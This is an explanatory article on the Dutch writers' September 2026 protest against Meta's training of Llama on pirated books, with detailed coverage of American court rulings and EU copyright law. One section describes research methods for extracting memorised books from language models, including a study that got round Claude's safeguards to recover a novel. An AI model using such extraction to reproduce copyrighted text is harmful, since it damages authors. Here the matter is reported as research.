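# The Dutch writers' protest at Meta's Amsterdam office over AI training (29 September 2026)

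## What happened at Meta's Amsterdam office, and who organised it?

At 10 a.m. on Tuesday 29 September 2026, Dutch writers, journalists and translators gathered outside Meta's Amsterdam office to protest against the use of their texts to train artificial intelligence. Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops Llama, a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Three Dutch organisations called the protest: Lira, which manages authors' copyrights; the Auteursbond, a guild of writers and translators; and the NVJ, the journalists' union. They want Meta and its competitors to agree to a collective licence that would give freelance writers payment, a say over what happens to their texts, and information about which texts the companies use. They are also preparing to take Meta to court.

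### The morning of 29 September

The protest was at Jollemanhof 15, about twenty minutes on foot from Amsterdam Central Station. The organisers call the site Facebook's headquarters in the Netherlands. More exactly, it is the office of Facebook Netherlands B.V., on the second floor of the Pakhuis Amsterdam building. Meta Platforms Ireland, in Dublin, is a separate company, which may matter in a lawsuit. The digital rights foundation Bits of Freedom (2025) named both companies as defendants when it sued Meta in another case.

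Children's Book Week, the yearly Dutch promotion of reading for children, began the day after the protest. The Auteursbond pointed this out in a press release, which Schaap (2026) published on the culture site Cultuurpers as *Schrijvers en Journalisten komen in opstand tegen Big Tech*. The organisers planned to hand over the demands on a large foam board and to have a coffee cart there. They hoped for "a moment of solidarity" among people who mostly work alone.

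The protesters shouted "Ons werk, afblijven!" (our work, hands off) and "Tengels af van onze teksten!" (paws off our texts), Claessens and de Goeij (2026) reported in *Journalisten en schrijvers in actie tegen Meta* for the journalism trade site Villamedia. The news agency ANP put the turnout at just over a hundred in a report published as Nieuws.nl's *Ruim honderd mensen bij actie schrijvers tegen Meta* (2026), which also gives a figure of about 150 from Thomas Bruning, general secretary of the NVJ, one of the organisers. The report went online at 11:35, little more than an hour and a half after the protest started, and does not explain how either number was reached. Beforehand, the organisers had promised only "a considerable, diversely composed group of authors", as quoted in Nieuws.nl's *Schrijvers en journalisten dinsdag in opstand tegen Facebook* (2026). Either number is small for organisations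 that speak for thousands of people, but the protest took place on a working morning, and turnout at a street protest is weak evidence of how much support a campaign has.

That morning, the writer and journalist Philip Dröge said on the television programme *Goedemorgen Nederland* that Meta's use of his and others' work was "ordinair jatwerk", roughly "plain thieving". The Auteursbond had used the word *jatwerk* as the name of an earlier campaign. Dröge is an ambassador for the new campaign, whose front page, *Stop het misbruik van onze teksten door big tech!*, is published by Lira, the Auteursbond and the NVJ. There he describes what the technology companies sell as "perverse recycling" of stolen work. He says they pulverise writers' language, throw it into a 3D printer and look on proudly.

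Folkert Jensma, a journalist for more than forty years and a board member of the NVJ, wrote the day before that he would be there too and was dreading it, because a journalist is used to standing on the sidelines and taking notes, preferably at home. His grievance in *We moeten Big Tech tegenhouden voor het de publieke ruimte volledig koloniseert* (Jensma, 2026) is partly about money but much more about authority over one's own work. He wrote that technology companies had sucked up everything he ever typed, and that anyone can now ask Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini to rewrite a piece in the style of Folkert Jensma. He found that uncanny, like meeting a digital replica of himself in the corridor. On the square he meant to call what the companies had done brazen theft and a colossal infringement of copyright, though he was well enough off not to need compensation. He thought a democracy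 needs a free press and a free domain of writers, artists, translators and scholars who decide for themselves who may have and exploit their work. Neither product he named belongs to Meta, which fits the organisers' position that the whole industry is the problem and Meta is where they start.

It is unclear whether anyone at the office accepted the foam board. According to the report on Nieuws.nl, the protesters wanted to hand their demands to Facebook, but the report does not describe a handover or include any comment from Meta.

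### Training, copyright and shadow libraries

A language model is a program with adjustable internal values, often many billions of them. Training means tuning those values on huge quantities of text. The program predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training procedure compares that prediction with what the author wrote and adjusts the values slightly to improve later predictions. After enough repetitions, the program can produce fluent text on nearly any subject. To train a model on a book, a company must first get a copy of it, and that step matters just as much in the writers' dispute.

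Copyright gives writers the exclusive right to copy their texts and make them public. It applies as soon as somebody writes something original, without registration, and in the European Union it generally lasts until seventy years after the writer's death. It protects the wording but not the facts or ideas. Anyone else needs permission, called a licence, to copy the text unless the law makes an exception. AI companies say that one such exception covers them. Noor van der Heijden, communications adviser at the Auteursbond, disputes that for pirated books. But in an interview with van der Ceelen (2026) in *Opstand.ai* on the day of the protest, she said that nobody had yet established whether the exception extends to training generative AI, and that the court would have to rule.

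Shadow libraries, such as LibGen and Anna's Archive, are online collections that copy and distribute books and articles without the rights holders' permission. They offer many complete books for free, which makes them attractive to companies looking for good text. According to DutchNews.nl's *Writers threaten legal action against Meta plunder practices* (2026), they also contain Dutch works, which is why the three organisations think Meta is accountable in the Netherlands.

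The organisers accuse Meta of taking texts from collections that others had built and training its models on them. Some of the campaign's supporters describe this inaccurately. In a call to join the protest, *Bescherm je werk en kom in opstand tegen Meta!*, Helt (2026) wrote that AI training involves Meta placing protected texts in shadow libraries, and that the organisations had told it to stop building these illegal datasets.

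The campaign's full name is *Diefstal van de eeuw – Ons werk, afblijven!*, "Theft of the century – our work, hands off!". In the Q&A in Lira, Auteursbond and NVJ's *Schrijvers, journalisten en vertalers komen in opstand tegen big tech*, the organisers describe the slogan as a "powerful and symbolic" label for the scale of what is going on. "Theft" would be wrong as a legal description, because someone who copies a book without permission infringes copyright but doesn't take the book from its author. The author may have lost the fee, the power to refuse, and perhaps some future readers or commissions.

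### Whom the three organisations represent

Lira is a collective management organisation that licenses the rights of thousands of Dutch authors together, collects the money and divides it among them. It intends to bring the case against Meta and would run the licence afterwards, so it has an institutional interest in a collective solution. The practical argument for one still seems sound, because individual novelists and freelance reporters can't negotiate with every AI company, and the companies wouldn't want to negotiate with each writer separately.

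The Auteursbond is more than a hundred years old and describes itself as the professional organisation for everyone who lives by the pen. It defends the incomes of writers and translators and advises them on contracts. The Auteursbond's *Authors take action* (2025) puts its membership at 2,000 in October 2025. The NVJ (Nederlandse Vereniging van Journalisten) is the union for journalists, with or without a staff job. In a joint statement, the Auteursbond's *Dutch writers and journalists demand that Meta ends illegal use* (2026), the two organisations say that together they represent "a large proportion" of the country's professional writers, including many freelancers, but they give no percentage.

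The campaign nevertheless represents only freelancers because of who owns the copyright. Dutch law normally treats an employer as the maker of what employees write for their job, so the rights to a staff reporter's articles belong to the newspaper and the reporter has nothing to license to Meta. Freelancers, including most authors and translators of books, keep their copyright unless they sign it away, but they have no company to bargain for them.

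Even a complete success for Lira would therefore leave a good part of Dutch journalism outside the arrangement. If Jensma wrote much of his forty years of work as an employee, the licence he was demonstrating for would not cover it.

NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of Dutch news publishers, did not join the action against Meta. Its director, Herman Wolswinkel, told reporters in February that he understood why others wanted to set legal boundaries, but that his organisation was giving priority to licensing deals with technology companies. DutchNews.nl quoted him as saying that "if that doesn't work out well, we don't rule out legal action". The difference in approach seems to come mostly from bargaining position. An AI company may want to buy a publisher's large archive and daily news directly, whereas a single freelance translator has too little material to negotiate a deal of her own.

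### From a bookshop window to a demand letter

The Auteursbond had held a street protest once before. On 17 October 2025 it launched a campaign called AI=Jatwerk with a Friday-afternoon protest on the Spui, a square in central Amsterdam, and a window display at the Athenaeum bookshop. Gustaaf Peek gave a speech and Hannah van Binsbergen gave a recital. The guild planned posters and flyers for the four largest Dutch cities and offered members a kit of campaign material for their social media.

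Its demands then were close to the present ones: writers should be able to choose whether AI trains on their work, those who agree should receive fair compensation, and developers should state clearly which datasets they use. The arguments for them were rather different, because several of the people the Auteursbond put forward said that machines could not do the work anyway. Anja Sicking, who chairs its section for literary authors, said that a novel is a form of contact between people that a computer system can never replace. Mattho Mandersloot, who translates from Korean, said that translation machines had improved much less in five years than everyone thinks.

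By September 2026, the organisers were warning that without a good arrangement more and more writers would disappear, leaving less room for imagination and less independent journalism. Van der Heijden told van der Ceelen that writers have to compete with systems made from their own work. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument that a machine cannot replace writers, since such a machine would do them little economic harm. The later argument better supports a claim for compensation, provided the harm is real.

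Between the two protests the guild found allies and the campaign acquired a legal edge. On 27 February 2026 the Auteursbond, the NVJ and Lira together sent Meta a formal demand letter, with two demands:

- Meta must stop using illegal sources of data, and must stop offering AI models in Europe that it trained on them.
- Meta must enter into discussions with the three organisations about an appropriate arrangement for the lawful use of copyrighted works in training.

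To meet the demand to stop in full, Meta would have to withdraw any affected model from the European market or train a new one without the disputed texts, because nobody has a reliable way to remove a book from a finished model. The organisers would probably accept much less, and seem to be using the threat to the models to give Meta a reason to talk. "We are not opposed to Large Language Models," said Liesbet van Zoonen, president of the Auteursbond, in the statement that went with the letter. She objected to a multi-billion-dollar industry taking the work without paying, and said that authors "are not a free resource for AI". Hanneke Verschuur, the director of Lira, made the same point in nearly the same words to the *Financieele Dagblad*, a business newspaper.

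Bruning argued that "without our work, there is no AI." This is hard to dispute for writers as a group, because a language model consists of what it has extracted from human text. The argument is much weaker for a single writer. Meta could probably drop one author's complete works from its training data without noticing the difference, and it could perhaps do without most of what has appeared in Dutch. This gives the organisations another reason to act as a group, besides their stated reason that asking each writer for consent is not feasible in practice.

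The organisations are demanding transparency as well as money. Verschuur said they want to know exactly which material the companies have used and what their revenue models are, in order to arrive at a fair payment system. Writers cannot find this out for themselves.

DutchNews.nl wrote on the day of the letter, a Friday, that Meta had "until Friday" to react, presumably meaning a week. Meta did answer at some point, but the content of its answer is much harder to establish because the public descriptions are very short and come from the other side. The organisers write on the campaign's site that Meta's reaction "offers no solution", and ANP reported this as their view in Nieuws.nl's *Schrijvers en journalisten dinsdag in actie tegen Facebook* (2026). According to de Goeij (2026), in *Lira, de Auteursbond en de NVJ organiseren actie tegen AI-bedrijf Meta*, the demand did not lead to an open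 conversation.

Meta's grounds for its reply are not clear from either phrase. It may have denied using Dutch texts, maintained that the use was lawful, disputed a Dutch court's jurisdiction, or declined to negotiate. Each position would require a different response in court, and the organisers presumably know which one they face.

### Opstand.ai and the count of supporters

On 23 September 2026, nearly seven months after the letter, the three organisations opened a public campaign around the website Opstand.ai (*opstand* means "uprising"). The protest followed six days later, and the organisers presented it as the start of a longer effort.

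The site asks visitors to sign a statement that endorses the call for a collective licence and helps to show that Lira acts for a broad and representative group of authors. The organisers told their members that this is "of essential importance" for the case. They intend to sue under the WAMCA, the Dutch law that lets an interest organisation go to court on behalf of a group, and the organisation has to make it plausible that it speaks for that group. The signatures may therefore matter more than the turnout at the Jollemanhof.

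The organisers have made signing easy. It is free, transfers no copyright to Lira and does not make the signer a party to the case. Writers need not belong to Lira, Auteursbond or NVJ. Translators qualify if their translation first appeared on the Dutch market, whatever language they translate into. Nobody has to show that Meta used their texts. The three organisations say many writers cannot establish this because AI companies disclose too little about their data. People who are not authors can sign through a separate button for sympathisers. Their names add to the public pressure but can hardly help prove that Lira represents authors.

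It is not known how many people have signed. The organisers promise to keep names private and to share only totals and anonymised information with the public and Meta, so they could publish a total. On 26 October 2026, four weeks after the protest, the front page of the site showed none and still described the lawsuit as in preparation. Campaigns usually display an impressive number, so the missing total is mildly discouraging, though the organisers could have tactical reasons to save it for the court.

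### Why the organisers chose Meta

DutchNews.nl reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also train models on Dutch writers' texts without asking or paying. The organisations behind the protest did not rule out further cases, and they want the eventual licence to bind every large technology company that uses texts for its AI products.

On their site, Lira, Auteursbond and NVJ say they chose Meta mainly because of its size and the evidence against it. They write that Meta is one of the world's largest providers of generative AI, and that it makes sense to bring a case of principle against a company with a large impact on the market. That is true, but it applies equally to Google or OpenAI. The evidence is more specific to Meta, which the organisers say is known to have deliberately trained its systems on texts it had not paid for.

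Even this wording, which is about not paying for texts, is broader than the planned lawsuit, which concerns only works taken from shadow libraries, or pirate collections. For that narrower accusation, the organisers rely heavily on what has come out in American lawsuits that authors filed against Meta well before anyone in the Netherlands sent the company a letter.

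## What did Meta do with pirated books, and what have American courts said?

Meta downloaded pirated books in bulk and trained its Llama models on them. It does not dispute this in court, but argues that American law allowed it. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Meta on that point. His ruling applied only to the thirteen authors who had sued, and he wrote that authors with better evidence would often win.

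Most of what is public comes from that lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta*, which the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers started in 2023. Their lawyers obtained internal messages and sworn testimony from Meta's staff. The best single account of the evidence is Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling of 25 June 2025, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Summary judgment is a decision without a trial, on facts that neither side seriously contests. Chhabria noted which facts the parties did contest, so the rest of his account is undisputed. The writers' claims in later filings are allegations unless Meta has confirmed them.

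### From licence talks to LibGen

Meta trained its Llama models on pirated books from the start. About two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The rest came from sites such as Wikipedia and from two book collections: Project Gutenberg, which offers mostly out-of-copyright books, and Books3, a dataset of nearly 200,000 pirated books that AI researchers shared for free.

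Meta wanted more books, which are good training material because they are mostly well written, and because their length and consistency help a model keep track of long passages. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". At first Meta tried to pay for them. It negotiated with several large publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta, and only one proposed a price. It also turned out that the right to license a book for AI training generally stays with the author, not the publisher, and no organisation could license those rights for many authors together.

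Meanwhile, Meta had found the books in shadow libraries, and the following facts are undisputed. It first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether the texts were worth training on, and planned to license the same or similar works if they were. In spring 2023, still without licences and "following escalation to CEO Mark Zuckerberg", it decided to train on the LibGen copies. It then checked LibGen against the catalogues of some publishers it had been negotiating with, found it already had most of their books, and ended the talks. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, which combines LibGen, Z-Library and other shadow libraries.

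Lira wants to be the kind of organisation that Meta could not find, so Meta's reason for giving up on licences is a decent argument for the collective licence that the Dutch writers demand. The reason is also convenient for Meta, which gave up on them only after confirming that it had the books for free.

It is less clear who gave the final permission. Chhabria recorded that the question reached Zuckerberg and what Meta did next, but did not record that Zuckerberg personally approved it. The authors have tried to make Meta reveal the blacked-out parts of a document about the approvals for using Anna's Archive. They invoked the crime-fraud exception, which removes the confidentiality of legal advice that a client sought to help commit a crime or fraud. A magistrate judge turned them down, and rejected a further set of challenges on 12 June 2026, according to the *Joint Case Management Statement*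 (2026) that the authors and Meta filed that month. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases, reported in the autumn that Zuckerberg will have to answer questions under oath for four hours.

Some of Meta's staff knew that LibGen was pirated. Literary Hub quoted an internal message whose writer worried about media coverage of Meta using "a dataset we know to be pirated, such as LibGen". The message makes an innocent explanation difficult, although one employee's remark is not a formal admission by the company.

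### Torrents, and what Meta may have uploaded

Meta downloaded both libraries by torrent, which is also undisputed. Torrent software collects small pieces of a file from many users who already have it, rather than from one central server, and puts them together. By default, BitTorrent, the system Meta used, also uploads. While it is still downloading a file, it offers the pieces it already has to other users, which the parties call leeching. It can go on offering the file once the download is complete, which they call seeding. BitTorrent gives priority to users who upload, so a company that wants files quickly has a reason to keep the default setting.

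In this way, downloading could have made Meta a distributor of pirated books. A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding, but apparently not leeching. The authors infer that Meta must have uploaded at least some of what it downloaded, and allege that it avoided blocking the uploads because that would have slowed its downloads. Meta replies that even if it uploaded something, this does not show that it uploaded any of their books. Chhabria left the matter open because the evidence was incomplete.

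Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025) reported that Meta found more evidence of its torrenting in late 2025, which forced a change to the case schedule. The authors say Meta disclosed that November that a former employee had torrented copyrighted works from LibGen. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's summary of their court papers, they also accuse Meta of destroying the record of its uploads by letting new logs overwrite old ones. Meta rejects the authors' claims about its handling of evidence.

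Nothing in the American evidence supports Helt's claim that Meta places texts in shadow libraries. If the allegation about uploading is right, Meta passed on pieces of books that were already in circulation. In the *Joint Case Management Statement*, the authors suing Meta also allege that it contributed resources to LibGen and Anna's Archive, partly by subsidising their data transfer costs. A year earlier, Chhabria had seen no evidence of such support. The Dutch organisations would do better to keep to the simpler accusation, which Meta does not deny.

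### The models, and whose texts went into them

Chhabria wrote that Meta added the downloaded books to the datasets for its Llama models, but he didn't specify which versions. Given his dates, and because LibGen is not among the sources he listed for Llama 1 and 2, Meta must have used the LibGen copies for a later version.

| Model | Release | Disputed books in the training data | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
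| Llama 1 and Llama 2 | February and July 2023 | Books3 | Undisputed |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Very probably LibGen, possibly Anna's Archive | Inference from the undisputed facts |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | Unclear, though Meta had both libraries by then | Inference from the undisputed facts |
| Muse Spark and Muse Glimmer | April and August 2026 | Printed books that Meta bought and scanned | Authors' allegation |

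The plaintiffs are mostly well-known American authors, and Chhabria had no reason to count Dutch titles. Meta downloaded such large datasets from the libraries that it very probably has copies of many of the Dutch books in them. It may not have trained on those copies, because developers usually filter their data first, often by language. Only Meta can tell a novelist who finds her book in LibGen whether it was used for training.

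Even less is public about Meta's use of journalism. In one American dispute, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues, from a period of seventeen years, as training material. A federal judge told Meta's lawyer in September 2026 that this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The first Llama models probably did train on newspaper articles, because Common Crawl copies the open web, including news sites. But those articles did not come from a pirate library, and the planned Dutch lawsuit is only about pirate libraries, so the NVJ's members may gain less from a court victory than the novelists who protested with them.

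### Project Vellum

Meta seems to have changed its methods in 2025. In *Entrepreneur Media v. Meta*, a case related to Kadrey's, the plaintiffs asked Meta in writing who had approved acquiring or scanning books. In its answers, Meta named the executives who approved buying and scanning printed books under the name Project Vellum, according to PayAuthors' summary of the filing, *Meta's verified answers name the executives who approved buying and scanning* (2026). Someone formally vouched for the answers on Meta's behalf, so Meta has admitted the project's existence.

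In *Winspear v. Meta Platforms* and parallel complaints of October 2026, authors allege, but have not yet proved, that from about the middle of 2025 Meta bought printed books in bulk, scanned them, converted the images into text and trained its new Muse models on the result. According to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026), their complaint is that Meta had no licence for any of this beyond having bought one copy.

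The authors also say that Meta labelled pirated book datasets "Unsafe" in a slide deck and cited a ruling against Anthropic, a rival AI company, as the reason for scanning printed books instead. The claim reached the public through Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026), a news item on the site of a company that sells AI writing tools, so some caution is in order until the deck is public. Meta is fighting to keep its lawyers' reasoning sealed. The claim is plausible, though, because Anthropic had earlier bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away, as Fortune (2026) reports.

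If the allegation is true, Meta may already have stopped using illegal sources for its newest models, for its own reasons, which was half of what the Dutch organisations asked for in February. Writers would have gained almost nothing from the change, because an author whose novel Meta buys and scans earns the royalty on one copy, or nothing if the copy is second-hand. It is also unclear whether the Muse models are free of the older pirated texts, since the Vellum filings concern only what Meta added, and Meta may have kept its old data.

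### How much of a book can Llama repeat?

A language model sometimes memorises parts of its training texts and can reproduce them word for word. If anyone could read a whole novel by asking a chatbot for it, this would clearly harm the author. Memorisation is also relevant to whether European law treats a trained model as a copy of the books.

In Kadrey's case, experts for both sides tested Llama with prompts designed to make it recite its training data, and found that it could reproduce very little of the plaintiffs' books. Meta's expert could not get any model to produce more than 50 tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) from them. The plaintiffs' expert got the Llama model most prone to recitation to produce 50 tokens in 60% of her tests, but conceded that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Meta had given its models extra training to prevent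 recitation, and Judge Chhabria concluded that this appeared to have worked.

Cooper and colleagues (2025) got a much more dramatic result for a few books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Because anyone can download Llama, the researchers could calculate the probability of an answer directly instead of asking the same question thousands of times. They took a passage of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first half, and computed the chance that it would continue with the second half exactly. They repeated this every few characters through the whole book. A passage counted towards their headline figure if the chance was above 50%. This test is strict because the model has to give each of the fifty correct tokens a probability of about 98.6% on average, so lucky guesses hardly affect the result.

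Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from 2024, passed the test on 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for the largest first-generation Llama model. In a later version of the paper, the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with only the opening of the first chapter and obtained nearly the whole novel. In the test, the figure for Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was only 0.13%, and most books in the study had results closer to that than to Harry Potter's.

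Later work suggests that models from other companies vary just as widely. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, but only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

So the court's experts were probably right about the plaintiffs' books, but it would be a mistake to extend their result to every book. Fame seems to matter most, since the web is full of quotations from Harry Potter and a training dataset may contain the text many times over. An ordinary Dutch novel with a print run of two thousand is much more likely to resemble *Sandman Slim*. Memorisation would therefore be a weak basis for a claim on behalf of all Dutch writers, though a few very well-known Dutch books might be exceptions. Somebody should test this, which would not be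 expensive with an open model.

### Why Meta won in June 2025

Meta did not contest that it had copied the authors' books without permission. Its defence was fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Dutch law has no direct equivalent, so the outcome does not carry over to the Netherlands, though the reasoning about harm may still be useful there.

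Chhabria sided firmly with Meta on the purpose of the copying. People read novels for entertainment or education, whereas Meta copied them to build a tool that edits emails, translates and writes code. American lawyers call such a use transformative. Meta expected to earn between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion from generative AI over ten years, which counted somewhat against the company. The nature of the books favoured the authors, since novels and memoirs are close to the core of what copyright protects, but courts rarely give this factor much weight. Meta had copied the books whole, which Chhabria thought reasonable because a model learns more from a whole book than from half of one.

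Chhabria gave the piracy surprisingly little weight. The authors argued that someone who starts from a stolen copy cannot be using it fairly. He answered that this assumed the copying was unlawful, which was the question the court had to decide, and that a judge must consider a download in light of its purpose. Because Meta downloaded the books to train Llama, and he found that training transformative, he considered the downloading transformative too. He added that the piracy could still matter if Meta's downloads had helped keep the shadow libraries going, but the authors had brought no evidence of that.

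The outcome then depended on harm to the market. The authors' main argument was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for AI training. Chhabria called this a clear loser because it is circular. An author could always claim to have lost the fee for the very use in dispute, and would then win every fair use case. This is awkward for the Dutch campaign, whose central complaint is that Meta did not pay for a licence. The complaint may do better in a Dutch court, which would not apply the fair use factors.

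Chhabria did find the market dilution argument persuasive, though the authors had hardly made it. A model trained on books lets people produce endless new books in a fraction of the time, and these can take readers away from human writers without copying a sentence. He thought people would still buy Agatha Christie's novels, but that a flood of machine-made detective novels could prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He expected romance and spy novels to suffer more than literary classics, and thought news might be especially exposed because its readers mainly want an accurate account of what happened.

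Meta and several law professors objected that a model's output should count only if it infringes copyright itself. In their view, copyright does not protect against ordinary competition, and a new detective novel has always been allowed to compete with an old one. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys a machine-made romance instead of a human one has still substituted one for the other, and that the model produces better romances because Meta trained it on human ones. He also thought scale mattered. One rival book does little damage to a writer, but nobody had previously had to consider a tool that could produce millions.

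He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had no evidence. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect of Llama 3's release on the sales of their books. The authors offered only brief references to AI-written books "flooding Amazon". They had not shown that Llama could write such books, that these competed with theirs, or how many sales they lost. They also had not compared the threat from Llama with the threat from a model that had never seen copyrighted books, which Chhabria considered the right comparison. He wrote that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one. *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, a summary in the U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair use cases, lists the outcome only as "Fair use found", which is correct but rather misleading because it omits that the authors lost for lack of evidence.

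That last comparison may be harder to win than Chhabria's confident tone suggests. A company could train a capable model on out-of-copyright books, licensed books and the open web, and people could flood bookshops with that model's output too. The authors would have to isolate the damage caused by training on their books in particular. It is not obvious how an economist would measure this, and the wider evidence on writers' lost income is a separate matter. The dilution theory is still one trial judge's view, and it did not decide the case where he set it out.

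### The ruling against Anthropic

Two days earlier, in the same court, Judge William Alsup had decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued over very similar conduct. He too held that training a language model on books was fair use, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that he and Chhabria disagreed on market harm and the role of piracy.

Alsup rejected the dilution argument. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books and which copyright law does not prevent. Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" because a teacher does not create a tool that one person can use to produce countless books.

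The positions were reversed on piracy. Alsup treated obtaining the books and training on them as separate uses, each needing its own justification. He found it fair for Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them, because each scan replaced a paper copy it owned and was not distributed. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in a permanent library whether or not it trained on them, and he ruled that later training did not excuse this. Anthropic faced a trial over damages for the pirated library, and settled with a class of authors and publishers for $1.5 billion. Lawyers were still fighting about their share of the fees in August 2026, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

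Alsup's approach is closer to what the Dutch organisations want to argue, because it makes the illegal source decisive, whatever the company did with the texts afterwards. But it also allows a company to buy one copy of each book, scan it and owe writers nothing further, which is awkward for the organisations. If Project Vellum is what the authors say it is, Meta interpreted the ruling this way.

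### The attempt to appeal, and what remains of Kadrey's case

The contradiction between the two judges gave Kadrey and the other authors a reason to appeal. On 8 June 2026 they asked Chhabria for permission to appeal before the rest of their case was finished. They asked to appeal one question, whether a company's eventual use of books in training makes it fair use to download them from a shadow library. MLex's *Authors seek to appeal US ruling* (2026) quotes them calling this "a pivotal question of law that no court of appeals has addressed". They left out his finding that they had failed to prove dilution, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey asks Judge Chhabria to certify for interlocutory appeal to 9th Circuit* (2026). Weld's *Meta Fights Authors' Bid For Quick Appeal In AI Training Case* (2026) reports that Meta argued the ruling raised no novel legal question that deserved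 early review.

Chhabria denied the motion for an interlocutory appeal on 8 July. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026) reproduces his short order, which is a win for Meta only on timing. He called the question difficult and wrote that "Judge Alsup's opinion makes a good point". He preferred to send the question to the court of appeals with the other issues, as "a tidy package", after giving a final judgment in at least one of the cases against Meta.

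The authors still have their claims about uploading. Fair use in training does not settle those, because copying a book and distributing it are separate rights under American law. In his 2025 ruling Chhabria wrote that sharing files between users in this way infringes copyright in the vast majority of cases. On 25 March 2026 he let the authors add a claim that Meta had helped other torrent users to infringe, but he called their explanation for raising it so late a "lame excuse" and spent much of the order criticising their lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta IP Judge Bashes Boies Schiller, But Lets Authors Amend Suit* (2026).

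Under the schedule from that month, the authors' next main brief is due on 11 December 2026 and Meta's on 11 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) reported that Chhabria planned to hear both sides on 25 February 2027. An appeal would come after that, so the Dutch organisations seem unlikely to see a higher American court rule on shadow libraries before 2028.

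### The October 2026 suits

Chhabria's ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs because Kadrey's case was not yet a class action at the time. Others could still sue Meta with better arguments, and many have. In the summer of 2026, a group of textbook authors filed what Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted as the sixteenth AI copyright suit against Meta. The publisher Elsevier's case has moved from New York to California, where Chhabria will probably hear it too.

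On 19 October 2026 two law firms filed five nearly identical suits for 292 plaintiffs, according to PayAuthors' *A fifth suit from the same firms* (2026). The complaints cover both the pirated books behind Llama and the scanned books that the authors say went into Muse. They also allege that Meta helped others to infringe through torrenting and removed copyright notices. Chhabria had rejected a claim about copyright notices in Kadrey's case because he had already found the copying fair, so the new claim about notices probably depends on the plaintiffs winning the rest of their case. Meta had not responded to the fifth complaint when PayAuthors published its summary on 20 October. The firms say they will eventually represent a thousand plaintiffs.

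These authors chose not to bring a class action because they want a jury to set damages for each book and object to class settlements that resolve claims "for pennies on the dollar". Under American law, a jury can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proof of financial loss, whereas the Anthropic settlement comes to about $3,000 per work (Sutton, 2026, *Droits d'auteur et IA*). The sixty authors in the Winspear complaint listed 232 works, so they could in theory receive up to $34.8 million. If the others have written about as much, a thousand plaintiffs could claim up to roughly $580 million. They would first have to defeat the fair use defence, probably before the same judge, and juries seldom award the maximum. Still, the threat of such damages gives Meta a reason to worry about shadow libraries, and no Dutch writer could have posed that threat alone.

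## Does European copyright law allow training on these texts?

European law probably allows Meta to train a model on lawfully obtained texts, unless the rightholders objected in the right way and in time. It very probably does not allow training on books from a shadow library. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has not yet ruled on either point. The most authoritative guidance so far is an opinion that one of its advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, delivered on 3 November 2026, five weeks after the protest.

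A Dutch judge would ask whether someone reproduced a protected text and, if so, whether a statutory exception covers that reproduction. If no exception applies, the copying infringes copyright, however useful the result. The judges in California instead weighed several factors to decide whether Meta's use was fair overall.

### Where the copying takes place

Collecting texts for training clearly falls under the EU's general copyright directive of 2001, which gives authors control over any "temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". To build a training dataset, a company downloads complete texts, saves them, and makes cleaned-up versions in the format its software needs. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site where legal scholars publish, describes these steps and concludes that they are generally illegal without a licence unless a specific exemption applies.

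During training, computers load those texts into memory in batches, and each load creates an additional, temporary copy. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), a legal analysis written before the opinion, argues that training "may involve acts of reproduction". *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) concludes that it does. An older exception, Article 13a of the Dutch copyright act (the Auteurswet), covers transient copies within a technical process, but it can hardly extend to a dataset that a company stores for months.

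It is much less certain whether the finished model is a copy too. A model consists of numbers, and nobody can read a novel by looking through them. But some models can reproduce long passages of their training texts, which would be impossible if nothing of those passages remained in the numbers.

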